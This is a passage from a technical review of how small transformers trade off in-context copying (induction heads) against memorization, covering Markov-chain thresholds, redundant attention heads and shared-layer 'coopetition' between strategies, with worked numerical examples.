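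It also allowed a check on the assumption that the two scores add. Suppose a network that copies well receives an old item with no match in the context. Attention then copies another item's label, which is wrong half the time, so the average loss is about w/2. The loss on new items with a match is about e^(−w). If that loss is 0.01, the loss without a match should be about 2.3, far worse than the 0.69 from guessing. Nguyen and Reddy found close agreement with this relation in the transformer runs in which copying faded.

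### Whether the two paths are independent

In the real transformer, the FFN receives attention's output along with the unlabeled item, so the two paths are not separate. Nguyen and Reddy propose the minimal model as a simplification rather than deriving it from the transformer, and they judge it by its predictions, which held in the full one-layer network.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* supports the central step with a proof for a different network, which has two attention layers and no FFN. This network stores memorized associations in its output matrix and needs an induction head to copy from the context. Once it has memorized its associations, the gradient that trains the induction head falls to a fraction f_r + (1 − f_r)·f_v of what it would otherwise be. Here f_r is the share of questions about tokens too rare to memorize, and f_v is the share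 of the remaining questions whose answer in the context differs from the memorized one. If both are 10%, the fraction is 19%.

The proof assumes a large vocabulary and fully learned associations. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, both shares are zero, so perfect memorization leaves no signal for learning to copy. Ordinary text always contains some questions that memory cannot answer, so memorization would delay copying but not prevent it.

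Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, replace the sum with a gate that chooses, for each input, between a memorizing predictor and one that reads the context. The memorizing predictor does poorly on items that have rarely appeared in training and improves with each repetition, while irrelevant examples in the context limit how low the other predictor's error can go. The gate therefore favors the context-reading predictor early in training and the memorizing one later, so in-context learning can fade without weight decay.

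This explanation works when memory ends up more accurate than in-context learning. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, both solutions can be perfect, and Chan and colleagues found that in such cases in-context learning sometimes persisted or coexisted with memorization. When they fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, to memorize certain data, its in-context learning got worse, but this result doesn't show whether a sum or a gate is the better description. Neither the sum nor the gate model covers strategies that share parts, which *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines.

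### Other optimizers

The theory depends on plain SGD. Memorization slows the learning of attention by shrinking its gradients, but gradient size has no effect under the worked model's idealized Adam, so c₁ would drop out of the equations for w and β. The 1.43 exponent therefore has no clear basis for a network trained with Adam.

Memorization speed also depends on the optimizer. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW memorized its modular addition problems in about 200 steps. With plain SGD and otherwise the same settings, its accuracy on those problems never rose above 1.9% in 20,000 steps, because strong weight decay overwhelmed the gradients. The comparison covered only one configuration with three seeds, but it shows that a threshold measured with SGD could be far off for AdamW.

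The competition itself seems to persist under a different optimizer. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) used AdamW to train state space models, an alternative to transformers, on sequences of key-value pairs. With the default starting weights, the models were still in a memorizing solution after 100,000 steps. With other starting weights they escaped, and how long this took depended on the starting value, much as β₀ determines when copying appears.

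*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) found a similar order of events in networks trained to generate data by removing noise. They generalized first and memorized after a time proportional to the size of the training set, and the pattern was the same with Adam. This proportional growth differs from the K^0.7 growth in Nguyen and Reddy's FFN, so the exponent probably depends on the task and the network.

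An experiment with frozen weights gives more direct support. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained small networks to learn a rule from data with many irrelevant inputs. On the hardest examples, all 20 optimizer configurations stayed near chance, at about 50% accuracy. Freezing the first-layer weights attached to the irrelevant inputs raised accuracy to 70.6% with SGD plus momentum, 68.5% with Adam and 69.0% with Muon.

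Hiding the irrelevant inputs after training did not help, so the damage happened during training. Fitting accidental patterns in those inputs may reduce the error that would otherwise train the rule, as in Nguyen and Reddy's theory, but Zhang and Liu leave the mechanism open. In another of their tasks, freezing such weights also removed Muon's 12-point advantage over SGD, so comparisons between optimizers depend on which weights can learn.

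### Larger networks and the role of capacity

Nguyen and Reddy's tests all used one layer, except for the two-layer check on the time to learn copying. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, including Reddy, trained standard transformers on three tasks, one adapted from Nguyen and Reddy's (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). On all three, the transformers switched from memorizing to generalizing as the data became more varied, and generalization faded with long training. The time before it faded grew more than proportionally with the variety of the data.

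Wurgaft and colleagues explain this without competing circuits. They propose that training trades off how well a solution fits the data against how complex it is. Memorizing fits better but becomes more complex with every additional task, so a network generalizes first and switches to memorizing only after enough training for the better fit to outweigh the complexity. A formula with three fitted constants closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training.

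But the formula describes the networks' behavior more than it explains it. It doesn't include starting weights, so it doesn't explain why seeds would split near the threshold. On some versions of the labeling task it also underestimated memorization of small datasets, and Wurgaft and colleagues corrected this by hand, multiplying the estimated complexity of the generalizing solution by five.

Their experiments with FFN width test capacity more directly. Wider FFNs moved the boundary, so that networks memorized more varied data. Both explanations predict this, as they did for the wider experts in the addition networks. However, networks above the apparent threshold kept drifting towards the memorizing solution until training ended at 100,000 steps. This favors slow learning over a hard limit, at least on the linear regression task where they show it.

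*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) shows that a shortage of data can produce a similar sequence without a race or a full memory. For an idealized learner of documents generated from a fixed set of topics, the specialized solution becomes accurate only when there are enough training tokens per parameter of the process that generates them. More topics mean more parameters, so above a threshold number of topics the in-context solution appears first and specialization replaces it later. This can hardly explain the switch in Nguyen and Reddy's networks, where the labels are free of noise and seeing an item once is in principle enough to learn its label.

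Nguyen and Reddy restrict their conclusion to the network they tested, writing that the architecture determines whether capacity or speed decides the outcome. Their main experiments used a single FFN width, 512, so they didn't look for a width at which I_K(∞) becomes infinite. Other networks may be close to such a limit, since Gibson and colleagues found both a speed threshold and a capacity threshold in one small transformer trained on Markov chains.

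## Markov chains: one threshold set by learning speed, another by capacity

A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, and the probabilities for its next state depend only on the current one. Gibson and colleagues used chains with 10 states, so a 10-by-10 table of transition probabilities defines each chain. They drew K tables at random and kept them fixed throughout training. They generated each training sequence by running one of the K chains for 256 steps, and trained a transformer to predict every next state. The sequences carry no label identifying their chain.

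The transformer has two layers, each with one attention head and an FFN, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It can estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence so far, or identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and use the transition table stored in its weights for that chain. Testing it on chains absent from training distinguishes the two methods, because it has no stored tables for those chains.

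### Four routes to a prediction

The task comes from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), which trained a two-layer transformer on between 4 and 2,048 chains. A mixture of four ideal methods reproduced the network's predictions almost exactly, and one method usually dominated. The dominant method depended on the number of chains, the length of training and the length of the context. Larger models switched between methods at different numbers of chains than smaller ones did.

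The methods differ in whether they estimate or recall, and in whether they use the order of the states. Park and colleagues tested whether a network uses order by shuffling the input, which barely changes the predictions of a network that only counts how often each state occurs.

Gibson and colleagues found the same four methods and traced each one to parts of the network. To do this, they replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

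| | Uses only how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from the sequence | The first attention layer averages the states, and the first FFN turns the average into a prediction | The two attention layers form an induction head |
| Recognizes the chain and recalls its table | The first attention layer averages the states, and both FFNs turn the average and the current state into a prediction | The second attention layer averages pairs of neighboring states, and the second FFN recalls the table |

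The induction head works in two steps. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it, so its vector holds both a state and its predecessor. In the second layer, the current position attends to every position whose predecessor matches the current state and averages the states at those positions. If the current state is 3, the average gives how often each state has followed a 3. Suppose 3 has occurred 20 times and 7 followed it 8 times. The best estimate of the probability that 7 comes next is then (8 + 1)/(20 + 10), or 30%. The added 1 and 10 come from treating all transition tables as equally likely beforehand. A network that only counted states would give 7 a probability of about 12% if 30 of the 256 states in the sequence were 7s.

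The recall route in the right-hand column starts from the same pairs, but the second attention layer weights them evenly and averages them. The first FFN has to encode each pair nonlinearly, because a plain sum of two vectors per pair would lose which state followed which. For example, the pairs 1→2 and 3→4 would have the same average as 1→4 and 3→2. The second FFN receives the average, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, together with the current state, and produces the stored probabilities. As a check, they inserted the second attention layer's output from one chain's sequence into a run on another chain's sequence. The network's predictions then followed the first chain's table.

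The two routes in the right-hand column therefore divide computation differently between attention and the FFNs. In the induction head, the second attention layer selects the relevant evidence, which leaves little for the second FFN to compute. In the recall route, attention only averages, and the FFN stores and retrieves everything.

Recalling a table helps because a short sequence is enough to identify its chain. With 128 chains, an ideal recall method that uses pairs of states gets close to its best loss after about 100 states, while an induction head takes around 10,000 to reach a similar loss. Recognizing a chain from state frequencies alone takes about 1,000 states and gets less reliable as the number of chains grows.

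### The threshold near 94 chains

The networks first predict from state frequencies. With few chains, they then learn to recognize the chain from those frequencies, and no induction head forms. With more than about 94 chains, an induction head appears abruptly. To locate this change, Gibson and colleagues measured how much of the second layer's attention goes to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. They counted the head as formed if this share passed 45% within 10,000 training steps.

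Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains with different seeds, each either formed the head early or failed to form it within 50,000 steps. Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer networks split between copying and memorizing in the same way.

As in the labeling task, networks that memorize later must have had the capacity from the start, and up to about 256 chains they appear to end up memorizing every chain. The network also has plenty of weights, about 91,000, while 94 tables contain about 8,500 free numbers (90 per table, from ten distributions with nine free probabilities each).

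The explanation that Gibson and colleagues offer is a race between circuits. They treat the prediction as a weighted average of two circuits' predictions,

p = g·p_a + (1 − g)·p_b

where p_a and p_b are the probabilities that the two circuits give the correct next state, and the gate g is a trained weight between 0 and 1. The loss is −log p, so its gradient moves g towards whichever circuit currently gives the higher probability. The gradient that trains circuit b is proportional to (1 − g)/p.

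For example, suppose circuit a gives the correct state a probability of 30%, circuit b gives it 10%, and g is 0.5. Then p is 0.2, and b's gradient is proportional to 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If g moves to 0.9, p rises to 0.28 and b's gradient falls to 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36, so b learns much more slowly even though neither circuit has changed. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even when the trailing circuit would eventually have been better.

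More chains make memorizing slower but barely affect how long the induction head takes to form. To find out what sets the head's speed, Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to an attention-only model and trained it on an endless supply of new chains. They found two weak regularities in the data that start training in the right direction, even though the two layers of an induction head are of little use without each other. One is that a random chain is in the same state two steps later 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 10% if all ten states were equally likely. This small excess is enough to make the first layer attend to the previous state.

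When they removed that regularity by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, attention to the previous state grew with the square of the training time, as their theory predicted, instead of linearly. In their theory, the time the head needs to form is proportional to N/log N for sequences of N states and does not depend on the number of chains.

### Slowing the induction head and helping recall

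If the threshold depends on a race, changing either circuit's speed should move it. Gibson and colleagues tried both.

To slow the induction head, they passed back to the weights only a tenth of the gradient for the first layer's attention to the previous state, while leaving that attention's effect on the network's output at full strength. The induction head depends on this attention, but recognizing a chain from state frequencies does not. They also trained for ten times as many steps, so that a slower head would still have time to form, and the threshold roughly doubled.

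A capacity limit cannot produce this shift. For any setting of its weights, the altered network computes exactly the same outputs as the original, so it can represent the same functions and store the same number of tables. If networks trained on more than 94 chains had failed to memorize for lack of capacity, slowing the induction head's learning would not have changed that. Instead, networks trained on well over 94 chains now memorized first.

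The threshold shift is small for a tenfold change. In Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer theory, the threshold rises about 27-fold when the copying circuit needs ten times as much learning signal. One possible reason for the smaller shift is that the reweighting slows only half of the induction head. It does not directly slow the matching step in the second layer, which in the attention-only model develops faster than attention to the previous state and largely determines when the head appears.

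The optimizer matters here because, in the worked model with two paths, merely shrinking a gradient has no effect under idealized Adam. Gibson and colleagues measured a similar effect of the optimizer in a network with two attention layers and no FFN between them. When they trained it with SGD to predict every state in a sequence, the induction head took longer to form on longer sequences, which have weaker gradients. With AdamW, the formation time stayed roughly constant.

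The paper's standard training recipe uses AdamW, but its controls for the two interventions use plain SGD. With SGD, the reweighting delayed the induction head at large K and left memorizing at small K unaffected, as a targeted slowdown should. With AdamW, the reweighting would still change training, because it shrinks only the part of each weight's gradient that passes through attention to the previous state, which alters the direction of the update. However, it would no longer be a simple tenfold slowdown. The argument against capacity holds under either optimizer, since neither affects what the network can represent, but the size of the shift is hard to interpret without knowing how much the head slowed.

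To help recall, the researchers gave each chain its own trained vector, which identified the chain to the network and was added to the input of the second FFN. The threshold rose about tenfold. In the controls, the extra vector sped up memorizing at small K and did not affect the induction head at large K.

This shift is larger, but it is weaker evidence for a race. The injected vector changes what the network computes by removing the need to recognize the chain, so the same weights can support more recall. It also makes recall more accurate, because without it, 256 states are often too few for a network that relies on state frequencies to tell similar chains apart, however long it trains. A faster start, more effective capacity and a better final loss would each raise the threshold, and the experiment changes all three together.

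### The threshold near 7,000 chains

Between the two thresholds, a network first forms an induction head and later switches to recalling tables. The switch takes longer as K grows, and Gibson and colleagues estimated the value of K at which the switch would never happen.

They measured the time from the appearance of the induction head until the training loss dropped below the best loss that estimating transitions can reach. Only a network that has memorized something can get below that loss. The wait rose steeply with K, the number of chains, and the sum of a linear term and a term proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)² fitted it well. Without the linear term, the fitted wait would be nine times as long at 6,000 chains as at 4,000, and infinite at 7,000.

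A second estimate comes from counting the chains a network has memorized. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain if the network's loss on its sequences was at least 0.001 lower than that of ideal transition estimates, a margin about as large as the chance variation in networks that never saw the same chain twice. Past about 256 chains, the networks memorized only some of them. Many runs were still improving, so the researchers fitted a curve to each one to predict the final share of chains it would memorize. The predicted share falls steadily as the number of chains, K, increases, and extending the line gives zero at about 5,000 chains.

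A storage limit is plausible at this scale, because seven thousand tables contain 630,000 free numbers, about seven for every weight in the network. But the threshold makes more sense as the point above which the induction head's estimates are more accurate than the network's recall, which worsens as the number of tables grows. With a fixed capacity alone, the network would store a shrinking share of the chains as K grew, but that share would never reach zero. If the threshold does depend on this difference in accuracy, longer sequences should lower it, because they improve the induction head's estimates.

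To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal model that can use only the recall route. It feeds pairs of neighboring states directly to one FFN (the encoder), averages the outputs into a task vector, and passes that vector and the current state to another FFN (the decoder). They then searched for the largest K at which the model still beat ideal transition estimates on its training chains.

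Adding a second hidden layer to the encoder made almost no difference. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the threshold about tenfold, from somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 chains to around 100. The threshold also grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to 100 numbers. The paper concludes that working out which chain produced a sequence is easy, and that the network is limited by how well it turns the answer into the right probabilities.

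The minimal model is better evidence for the bottleneck's location than for its size. The transformer's second FFN has one hidden layer, and the minimal model with a matching decoder reaches its limit at around 100 chains, far below 5,000 or 7,000. The full network may do some of the decoding elsewhere, since its second FFN also receives the first FFN's output. Each run in the searches also stopped after 400,000 steps, so a decoder that learned slowly would have looked like one that lacked capacity.

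### An FFN in place of the induction head

The recall route can be useful without stored tables. If a task vector records the sequence's transition counts for all 100 possible pairs, an FFN could read the relevant row from it and make the same predictions as an induction head, for new chains as well as old ones.

Gibson and colleagues tested this in the full transformer by clamping the second attention layer to attend uniformly throughout training. Attention can then no longer match states, so no induction head can form, and any network that generalizes from transitions has to use the averaged pairs and the second FFN.

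All four methods, including accurate estimates for new chains, reappeared once the residual stream had about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair. In these networks, the second FFN had taken over the induction head's work. Narrower networks could not carry the whole table of counts through the stream, so they did not develop all four methods.

Whether the two components can substitute for each other therefore depends on width. With a residual stream of 100 or more dimensions, either the second attention layer or the second FFN can generalize to new chains. The standard network has 64, so the FFN apparently cannot take over this job from the induction head. Recall still competes with the induction head at that width, but it is a different solution that fails on new chains.

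Width alone doesn't make the recall route generalize. The minimal model still memorized when there were few chains, even when its task vector had room for all 100 counts. With enough chains, its predictions approached those of an induction head. Gibson and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the task vectors of ordinary transformers that had memorized their chains. The classifiers could recover which chain was likely, but not the transition counts with much accuracy.

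### A limit or a long wait

Both estimates of the upper threshold rely on extrapolation. The waiting-time estimate extends a fitted curve to the point where the wait would be infinite. The other extends each run to its expected end, then extends the trend across K. Both estimates come from four seeds trained on the same set of chains. The runs nearest the threshold are the most useful for distinguishing a true divergence from a steep but finite rise, but they also take the longest to finish.

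Wurgaft and colleagues provide a rival account in which waits can become extremely long without a limit. Their trade-off between fit and complexity gives the log-odds that a network uses the memorizing solution as

log-odds = γ·t^(1−α)·A − B

where t is the number of training steps, A is how much lower the loss of memorizing is, and B is the penalty for its extra complexity. The switch from generalizing to memorizing happens when the two terms are equal, at

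t = (B/(γA))^(1/(1−α))

They estimate each method's complexity by compressing its program together with the data it needs. A memorizing program needs a table with one entry per task, so B grows with the number of tasks. A shrinks, because with very many tasks the memorizing solution predicts nearly the same things as the generalizing one. If α is 0.5, doubling B and halving A makes the wait 16 times as long. The wait can grow without bound as A approaches zero, but it is finite for any finite number of tasks on which memorizing still has a lower loss.

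In this account, capacity is a gradual cost. The penalty B depends on a fitted exponent, which Wurgaft and colleagues found decays exponentially as the FFN gets wider. The account includes no size at which memorizing becomes impossible, so it implies that a network trained on 8,000 Markov chains would memorize some of them if it trained for long enough.

Their own experiments show how long the switch to memorizing can take. In one task, the network predicts draws from one of many urns, each with its own mixture of balls. They trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512 to observe the switch. The last switches they observed came later than the formula predicted. Gibson and colleagues used 1 million steps to train the networks behind their map of the four methods, but on a different task, so the step counts are not directly comparable.

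The learning rate can also cause what looks like a capacity limit. With a constant learning rate, the transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues trained often got stuck partway to the memorizing solution. Lowering the rate during training let some of them continue, but not reliably. In one setting it worked with a warm-up of 500 steps and failed with one of 5,000, and longer training sometimes led to a new plateau. A predicted final share of memorized chains, like the one behind the estimate of 5,000, could therefore reflect the optimizer as well as the network's capacity.

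More chains also mean less data for each. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) separated these two effects in six-layer transformers trained on several kinds of task, including Markov chains with six states. Three main tasks supplied 90% of the training data, and a varying number of minor tasks shared the other 10%. As the number of minor tasks grew, the networks changed from recalling known tasks to learning from the context. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per minor task constant, the change disappeared over the range they could test. Widening the residual stream from 32 to 512 dimensions or training longer only postponed the change. They attribute it to the amount of data per task, not to capacity.

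The same dilution occurs in the Markov chain networks. Training for a million steps with 128 sequences each gives 128,000 sequences per chain when K is 1,000, but only about 18,000 when K is 7,000. Dilution alone should lengthen the wait roughly in proportion to K and cannot make it infinite, so a real divergence would still need another cause. The test by Yan and colleagues also matches this case imperfectly, because their networks relied more on the context as training continued, whereas the Markov chain networks between the two thresholds rely on it less.

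The complexity account explains the threshold near 94 less well. Passing back a tenth of one gradient changes neither how well the two solutions fit the data nor how complex they are, so A and B stay the same and the formula doesn't explain why the threshold doubles. The fitted constants α and γ might change, since they depend on how the network learns, but the formula would then describe the shift only after the fact. Wurgaft and colleagues also haven't fitted their account to Markov chains, where it would have to cover four methods instead of two, although they expect the extension to be straightforward.

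## Eight attention heads that can each do the same job

The upper threshold in the Markov chain networks may come from a shortage of capacity. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, studied a network with far more capacity than its task requires. Any one of its eight attention heads could have done the whole job, but training spread the job over several of them.

### The task and the network

Each training sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matches one of the first two. The network has to predict the third image's label. If the sequence is A, 0, B, 1, A, the answer is 0. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the network can't memorize them and has to copy the right one from the sequence. With 50 characters and five labels, there are 78,400 different training sequences.

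The network has two attention layers with eight heads each and no FFNs. It solves the task with induction heads like those in the Markov chain networks. The first layer attaches each image to the label after it, and the second finds and copies the label whose image matches the third image. For a while, accuracy stays at 50% because the network guesses between the two labels in the sequence. Then it rises abruptly to 99.99%, and the network also handles characters and pairs of labels that it never saw in training.

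To study how this circuit forms, the researchers clamped parts of it during training. They clamped activations instead of weights because trained layers don't always transfer well between networks. When they copied the first layer of a trained network into a new one and trained only the second layer, that layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights. Networks with different starting weights seem to write the same information into the residual stream in different directions, so even a perfect first layer can be hard for another network's second layer to read.

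Clamping let them split the circuit into three parts: passing each image on to its label, matching the third image, and copying the label. When they clamped everything except copying to a perfect solution, copying improved smoothly. When they clamped everything except matching, matching improved with little or no plateau. The long plateau at 50% therefore seems to arise because each part helps little until the others work.

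### Removing heads from the finished network

Singh and colleagues measured each second-layer head's strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads behaved like induction heads to some degree. Head 3 was the strongest and the first to emerge.

| Second-layer heads left on after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except one of the weaker heads | Almost unchanged |
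| All except Head 3 | About 98% to 99% |
| Only Head 3 | About 98% |
| Only Head 2 | 75% |
| Only Head 5 | 65% |

Heads 2 and 5 both contribute something, since each one, when left on alone, scores above the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. The seven weaker heads together can replace Head 3. Removing one head at a time would instead suggest that seven of the eight heads do nothing and that Head 3 hardly matters.

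These results make sense if the heads' contributions are simply added together. Suppose that, on a typical sequence, Head 3 raises the correct label's score 4 points above the wrong one's, and each of the other heads adds 0.6 points. The total lead is 8.2. It drops to 4.2 without Head 3 and to 4 with Head 3 alone, so the answer is right in both cases. The loss is more sensitive than accuracy, since removing Head 3 in this example raises it about fiftyfold, from 0.0003 to 0.015. When Singh and colleagues switched the heads on one by one, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell with every head they added, and the same happened when they left Head 3 off throughout.

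### Training with a single head

They then trained the network eight more times from the same starting weights, each time leaving a different second-layer head on and switching off the other seven from the first step. All eight networks reached near-perfect training accuracy, but the jump from 50% came later than in the full network.

Head 3 could therefore do the whole job alone, so limited capacity can't explain why the other heads took part. Singh and colleagues conclude that the extra heads help the network learn faster, although it doesn't need them in the end.

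The worked model of interchangeable paths has the same property. One path that starts at 0.01 takes 2.3 units of time to produce half of the correct output, whereas eight such paths together take 1.2. Gradient descent improves all eight paths at once until the task is solved. By then little error is left, so there is little pressure to move the work into a single path.

The experiment can't show what happens when a head is too small for its job, because every head had enough capacity. Heads were switched off, but none was narrowed or given a task too hard for it. The result shows that work can spread among heads without capacity pressure, but not how much more such pressure would make it spread.

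### How far the race explains the division

Head 3 learned fastest when it trained alone, and it was also the first and strongest head when all eight trained together. The theory of racing pathways from Saxe and colleagues would predict this, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be in such a race. They repeated the experiment with five sets of starting weights, giving 40 heads in total. Heads that learned faster alone tended to be stronger in the full network, but this relationship was weaker than the one between a head's strength and its accuracy after training with the others switched off.

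The order of the remaining heads doesn't fit the idea that each head learns independently at its own speed. Head 1 was the third slowest of the eight when it trained alone, so it should have ended up among the weakest. In the full network, however, it was the second to emerge and the second strongest.

The researchers suspected that the later heads learn to correct the mistakes Head 3 leaves behind, and tested this in several ways:

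- With only Head 3 switched on, the finished network got 1,553 sequences wrong. If the other heads had specialized in these, they should have done better on them than on the rest. They generally did worse. Head 5 alone got 56% of them right, compared with 65% of all sequences, so these were probably just hard sequences.
- When the researchers gave each head perfect attention, so that it only had to copy, Head 3 made its few remaining mistakes mostly on two of the five labels. Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two, which supports the idea. But Head 3 made only 58 mistakes in total under these conditions, and only Head 1 did better on them than on other sequences.
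- They trained networks with Head 3 and one other head. The loss curves came close to that of the full network, but the order in which the pairs learned still didn't match the order in which the heads emerged.

Singh and colleagues leave the question open. The mismatch may arise because the heads share a first layer. A head that trains alone can't learn until the first layer supplies the information it needs, but in the full network the first layer may already have trained alongside Head 3 by the time Head 1 starts to learn. Their ablations make this plausible, since the first-layer head that contributed most served second-layer Heads 1, 2 and 3, but they didn't test the explanation directly.

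The optimizer may also affect the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* describes a simplified form of attention in which heads grow one at a time under gradient descent while the others stay near zero. An idealized version of the Muon optimizer removes this effect. Singh and colleagues used Adam. Based on the worked model, Adam would probably leave slower heads a larger share than gradient descent would, which may partly explain why the seven weaker heads can together match Head 3.

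### Two strategies that share a layer

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, shows more clearly what shared parts can do. The network again has two attention layers with eight heads each, and the sequences have the same form, but the data now contain 12,800 characters, each with a fixed label. The network can therefore copy the label from the sequence, as before, or learn each character's label.

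The network first learned to copy, then gradually replaced copying with a mixture of in-context and in-weights learning. It had learned which label belonged to the third image, but could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence. When the label was absent, the network was right only 0.08% of the time. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning, shortened here to "recall".

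To see which strategy was dominant, they swapped the labels of the two images. If a character had label 24 in training and the sequence now pairs it with 25, a network that copies the label from the sequence outputs 25, while one that recalls the label from training outputs 24. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from copying to recall.

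The researchers located this shift by building hybrid networks from weights saved at different points in training. In one set, the second layer and output matrix came from the end of training, when the network relied on recall, and the first layer came from an earlier point. After the initial plateau, each hybrid behaved like the network that supplied its first layer, copying if that network had copied, even though its second layer came from a network that recalled. In the other set, the first layer came from one checkpoint and the second layer from later ones. These hybrids behaved as the network had at the first layer's checkpoint.

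Both strategies therefore use nearly the same second layer, which attends to a label that matches the third image and copies it. The first layer determines what counts as a match. When its heads attend to the previous token, each label's vector describes the image before it, so the network copies the label that follows the matching image. When they attend to the label itself, the third image can be matched only to the label it had in training, so the network recalls that label.

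### How the rival strategy helps

If the two strategies only competed, copying should be easiest to learn when recall is impossible. But when the labels were randomized in every sequence, so that only copying worked, the network got stuck near the loss of guessing between the two labels. When the same training was repeated with the second layer and output matrix fixed at their final weights from the ordinary run, which had ended up using recall, the first layer learned to copy quickly.

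This result also shows how a failed run can be mistaken for a capacity limit. The stuck network had the same size and form as the one that succeeded, so it could represent the solution, but training had not produced a second layer that worked.

The borrowed second layer came from a network that had once copied, so it may have kept something from that period. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on data that allowed only recall and borrowed its second layer at various points in training. Copying emerged when the layer came from between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training, but not when it came from earlier or later. The earlier layers had presumably learned too little to be useful, and the researchers suspect the later ones had become too specialized in recall.

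Timing also mattered in the opposite direction. When the recall-only network continued training on the ordinary data, where both strategies work, copying appeared for a while after an early switch but never after a late one. Copying therefore requires recall to be partly but not fully learned.

Another experiment blocked copying by preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token. If copying and recall only competed to reduce the same error, recall should then have developed faster, but it developed much as before. Either copying removes little of the error that trains recall, or it helps recall about as much as it competes with it.

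### What shared parts do to the theory

The theories of Nguyen and Reddy and of Gibson and colleagues include only competition between circuits, in which one circuit's progress shrinks the gradient that trains the other. They omit an opposite effect, which appears in the worked model if the two paths share a second weight s and so contribute a·s and b·s. The gradient that trains a is the remaining error times s. Progress on b reduces the error, but it also trains s, which can increase the gradient for a.

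Suppose a, b and s all start at 0.1, and a learns so slowly that it barely changes while b and s learn. The table compares the size of the gradient on a with the size it would have if path a had its own second weight, still at 0.1.

| Remaining error | Shared weight s | Gradient on a, shared weight | Gradient on a, separate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
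| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

When the two components share a weight, the competing component first makes *a* learn three and a half times as fast and only later slows it down, whereas with separate weights it only slows *a* down. A theory that treats the paths as independent therefore gets the direction of this effect wrong for part of training. It would also mislead an experimenter who slowed one component and expected the other to take over, because the other might depend on the first and also do less.

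The researchers' own toy model is more elaborate. It has four vectors, a, b, c and d, of which b and c are shared. Copying works when a, b and c are all correct, and recall works when d, b and c are. If E₁ and E₂ are the errors of copying and recall, the loss is

(E₁ + μ)·E₂ + α·‖a‖²·‖d‖²

The last term penalizes having both a and d, and represents the competition for the first layer. Recall is slower to learn because d has 160 entries and a has 20. When μ is above zero, only perfect recall can bring the loss to zero, so copying appears first and later fades. When μ is zero, copying is just as good, and it stays because it was faster to learn.

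The toy model predicts that copying will persist in real networks if it is as reliable as recall. Copying is ordinarily slightly less reliable because the matching image in the sequence is a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers made the two images identical, copying persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer transformer with FFNs. The toy model assumes both the sharing and the competition, so it can't establish that the transformer works this way, but the prediction was not one of its assumptions.

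Shared parts also matter when a network can implement one strategy in several ways. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* describes a network with three attention layers of one head each, in which an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The first two circuits rely on the same first-layer head and cooperate. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses the layers differently and competes with both. As a result, the size of a circuit's own starting weights poorly predicts whether it wins. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need a large starting weight that belongs to the circuit in layers 2 and 3, perhaps because this holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3.

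### Redundancy without dropout

Dropout encourages redundancy because it can switch off any unit at any training step. Singh and colleagues trained without dropout, but backups still developed. The first layer also had backups, with three heads attending to the previous token. Redundancy of the kind found in large language models can therefore arise from ordinary gradient descent.

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained one attention layer to predict symbols that depend on several groups of earlier positions, some more influential than others. At first all the heads attended to the most influential group. Then one head moved to the next group while the others made up for its lost contribution, and eventually each head had its own group. The few-shot task has essentially one pattern for the second layer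 to learn, so training may never have pushed its heads apart.

Extra heads can also do harm. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a model that has to find one informative token among noisy ones and averages its heads' outputs. Each head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that has learned nothing useful can't give every token zero weight, and it keeps adding noise. In the network of Singh and colleagues, the weaker heads lowered the loss, so whether redundancy helps depends on the task and on how the network combines its heads.

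An ablation can be harmless without a backup if the network never used the removed component. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, which one attention layer can do. Depending on the starting weights, removing the second attention layer either left accuracy intact or reduced it to about zero. In the first case, the network had not learned to use the second layer for sorting. Both kinds of network sorted perfectly at the training length, but only those that used the second layer could sort much longer lists.

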